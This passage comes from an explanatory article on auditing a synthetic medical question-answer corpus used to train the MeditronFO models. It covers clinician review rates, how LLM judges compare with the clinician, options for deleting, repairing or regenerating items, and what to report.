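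If 16.7% of the earlier corpus was defective and the filter removed only defective items, amounting to 8% of the corpus, about 9% of the remaining items would still be defective, apart from any whose only fault was a truncated answer. The real figure could be higher, because the filter probably also removed some sound but difficult questions.

### Two LLM judges check the new data

The team then used two LLM judges, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and its open model Gemma-4-31B, to screen 200 items from each dataset in the changed corpus. One judge flagged 12.2% of the items and the other 9.7%.

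Interpreting these figures requires knowing how the judges compare with a clinician. When the team tested them on the 60 items the clinician had read, the judges found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. These counts are very small, and the Wilson interval for three out of six runs from 19% to 81%, but the results give no reason to trust the judges with medical facts.

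A looser screen, which flags any item with a bad score on any criterion, identified the rejected items better. The last two columns show what would have happened if the team had deleted every flagged item from the sample.

| Screen | Rejected items flagged | Accepted items flagged | Items left | Rejected items among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60 | 16.7% |
| One judge | 9 of 10 | 17 of 50 | 34 | 2.9% |
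| The other judge | 8 of 10 | 11 of 50 | 41 | 4.9% |

The judges must have flagged some of the rejected items without noticing their factual errors. This can happen because a poor answer often has several weaknesses. The screen might therefore miss an answer whose only weakness is a wrong dose.

The same loose screen provides the best available evidence that the repairs helped. It flagged 43% and 32% of the old items, compared with 12.2% and 9.7% of the new ones. The drop is much too large to be sampling error, although the mix of sources differed between the two samples.

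The drop can't be converted into a defect rate, though, because the judges' error rates on the old items don't carry over to the new ones. On the old data, the judges flagged 34% and 22% of the items the clinician had accepted. At those rates, they would have flagged at least as large a share of the new corpus even if it had no defects. They flagged far less, so either the acceptable items must have changed too, or the different mix of sources suited the judges better. Perhaps many of the old items had small flaws that the clinician tolerated and the repairs removed.

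A clinician would have to read some of the new items to settle this, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report no second clinician audit. There is therefore no expert estimate for the corpus they trained on, because the 16.7% figure applies to one they no longer use.

### Deleting items

The most obvious response to an audit is to delete the items that reviewers rejected. This is worth doing, but it has almost no effect on the corpus. If one sixth of 338,000 items are defective, deleting ten of them lowers the defect rate from 16.667% to 16.664%. A developer could then truthfully report that all 50 items left in the sample are sound, but that would give no information about the hundreds of thousands that nobody read.

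Deletion can work if developers apply a screen to the whole corpus. If the looser screen had performed on the earlier corpus as it did on the 60 items, deleting everything it flagged would have cut the rejected fraction to between 3% and 5%, but would also have removed between a fifth and a third of the acceptable items. Synthetic examples cost little enough to generate that many developers could accept that loss. The greater risk is that the judges rate easy, conventional cases higher, so that the screen removes the difficult ones that the vignettes were supposed to provide.

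These estimates are also very uncertain. Only one or two rejected items remain in the sample after screening, and the upper limits of the Wilson intervals are 15% and 16%.

### Repairing the cause or regenerating

When the auditor can find a common cause for rejected items, fixing it is usually better than deleting them. In Guidelines QA, ten questions come from each guideline. If a rejected question repeats an error in its guideline, the other nine may be wrong too, and a clinician can check the guideline instead of each question. If the guideline is correct and the generator introduced the error, the developer can look for similar errors elsewhere.

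If one sixth of a pipeline's output is defective and the developer regenerates those items without changing the pipeline, about one sixth of the replacements will be defective too. Regenerating a truncated answer makes sense once the developer has raised the length limit or fixed whatever else cut it short. A program can then check every answer in the corpus for truncation, so experts don't have to.

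A developer can also regenerate the answers with a different model, which sometimes fixes a problem that reviewers would miss when judging items one at a time. Training on the MeditronFO data lowered the score of Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, from 63.4 to 42.9 on a test of following instructions. When the team had Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B write the answers instead of gpt-oss-120b, the score was 49.7, which recovered about a third of the loss. Part of the problem was therefore the style of gpt-oss-120b's answers, and a clinician who judges whether an answer is medically sound has no reason to reject it for that style.

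### Dropping a source

If one source has far more defects than the others, a developer may want to drop it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested what each source contributed by training models without it. For Apertus-70B, removing Synthetic Curated QA lowered the average score on four medical exams from 55.9 to 54.9 and the score on HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers against physicians' criteria, from 49.3 to 48.8. A second training run on the full corpus scored 55.2 and 49.5, so the losses were not much larger than the differences between two runs on the same data.

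Dropping the set that supplied most of the rejected items would therefore have lowered these scores only slightly, and training would have taken 45% fewer steps. But the scores are weak evidence of whether dropping it would have made the model safer, because a model could give dangerous advice in one answer out of 500 with hardly any effect on its average score.

Dropping all three synthetic sets more clearly hurt performance. An LLM judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. Without the synthetic data, the trained model's win rate, counting ties as half a win, fell from 89.1% to 84.6% for Apertus-70B and from 75.3% to 65.7% for Apertus-8B. The synthetic data seems to have helped with open-ended answers, so a developer would have good reason to try repairing it before dropping it.

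### Reading more before deciding

Reading more items helps when the interval includes the developer's limit. With a limit of 15%, the audit of 60 items would have left the decision open. With a limit of 5%, the corpus would already have failed, and further reading would only have delayed the repairs. If the developer had read another 140 items and the rejected fraction had stayed the same, the interval would have narrowed to about 12% to 22%.

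An auditor might still read more items from a suspicious set, topic or template to find the cause. Reading another 40 items from Synthetic Curated QA would have given a much better idea of whether that set was really worse and what was wrong with it.

### A fresh sample after the repair

After a repair, the old rejected fraction still applies to any source the developer left alone, but not to the parts that changed. Re-reading the original items can check whether their specific faults are gone. It can't show how common defects are now, because the developer designed the repair around those items. A new instruction might correct the dose in one rejected answer and leave the same mistake in many differently worded ones. The repair might also introduce faults that the old items never had.

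The auditor therefore needs a fresh random sample from the changed corpus. To show that fewer than 5% of the new items were defective, the MeditronFO team could have a clinician read 181 items and accept the corpus if the clinician rejected no more than four. At five minutes per item, the review would take about 15 hours. A corpus with a true rejection rate of 2% would pass about 70% of the time.

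To find out whether the repairs worked, the developer has to compare old and new items. The first audit is a poor baseline because it was so small. No matter how many new items the clinician read, the improvement would be statistically significant only if the clinician rejected fewer than about 7% of them. The clinician might also have become stricter or more lenient since the first audit.

In a better design, the clinician would review fresh items from both versions in random order, without knowing which version each item came from. About 110 items from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16.7% to 5%. The developer would need to keep a copy of the old version.

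Developers should also report how many times they repaired and re-audited. A corpus with a 5% defect rate has a 42% chance of passing the plan that allows up to two rejections in 60 items. If the developer makes three ineffective repairs and draws a new sample after each, the chance of at least one pass is 80%. Reporting only the last audit would make the corpus look better than it is.

### What to report

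Medical research already has templates for this kind of disclosure. Under the *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies*, researchers should describe how they produced their labels, including the annotators' guidelines, experience and level of agreement. A developer who acts on an audit also has to explain what changed afterwards. The table applies a short checklist to the MeditronFO audit.

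| What to report | MeditronFO |
|---|---|
| Which version of the corpus the reviewers read | An earlier version, not the one used for training |
| How many items came from each source | 60 in total, with no breakdown by source |
| Rejected items, the interval and the kinds of fault | 10 of 60 (Wilson interval 9–28%), with counts of factual errors, hallucinations and unsafe recommendations |
| Who reviewed the items, and how well reviewers agreed | One clinician, so there is no measure of agreement |
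| How any LLM judge compares with the reviewers | Tested on the same 60 items; missed half the factual errors |
| What the developer deleted, repaired or regenerated | Regenerated truncated answers and dropped items whose answers never matched the label |
| Results from a fresh expert sample, including failed rounds | None reported; two LLM judges screened 200 items per dataset |
| How the trained model behaves | Tested on medical exams, open-ended medical answers and general skills |
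| Whether outsiders can repeat the audit | Yes, the data, code and models are public |
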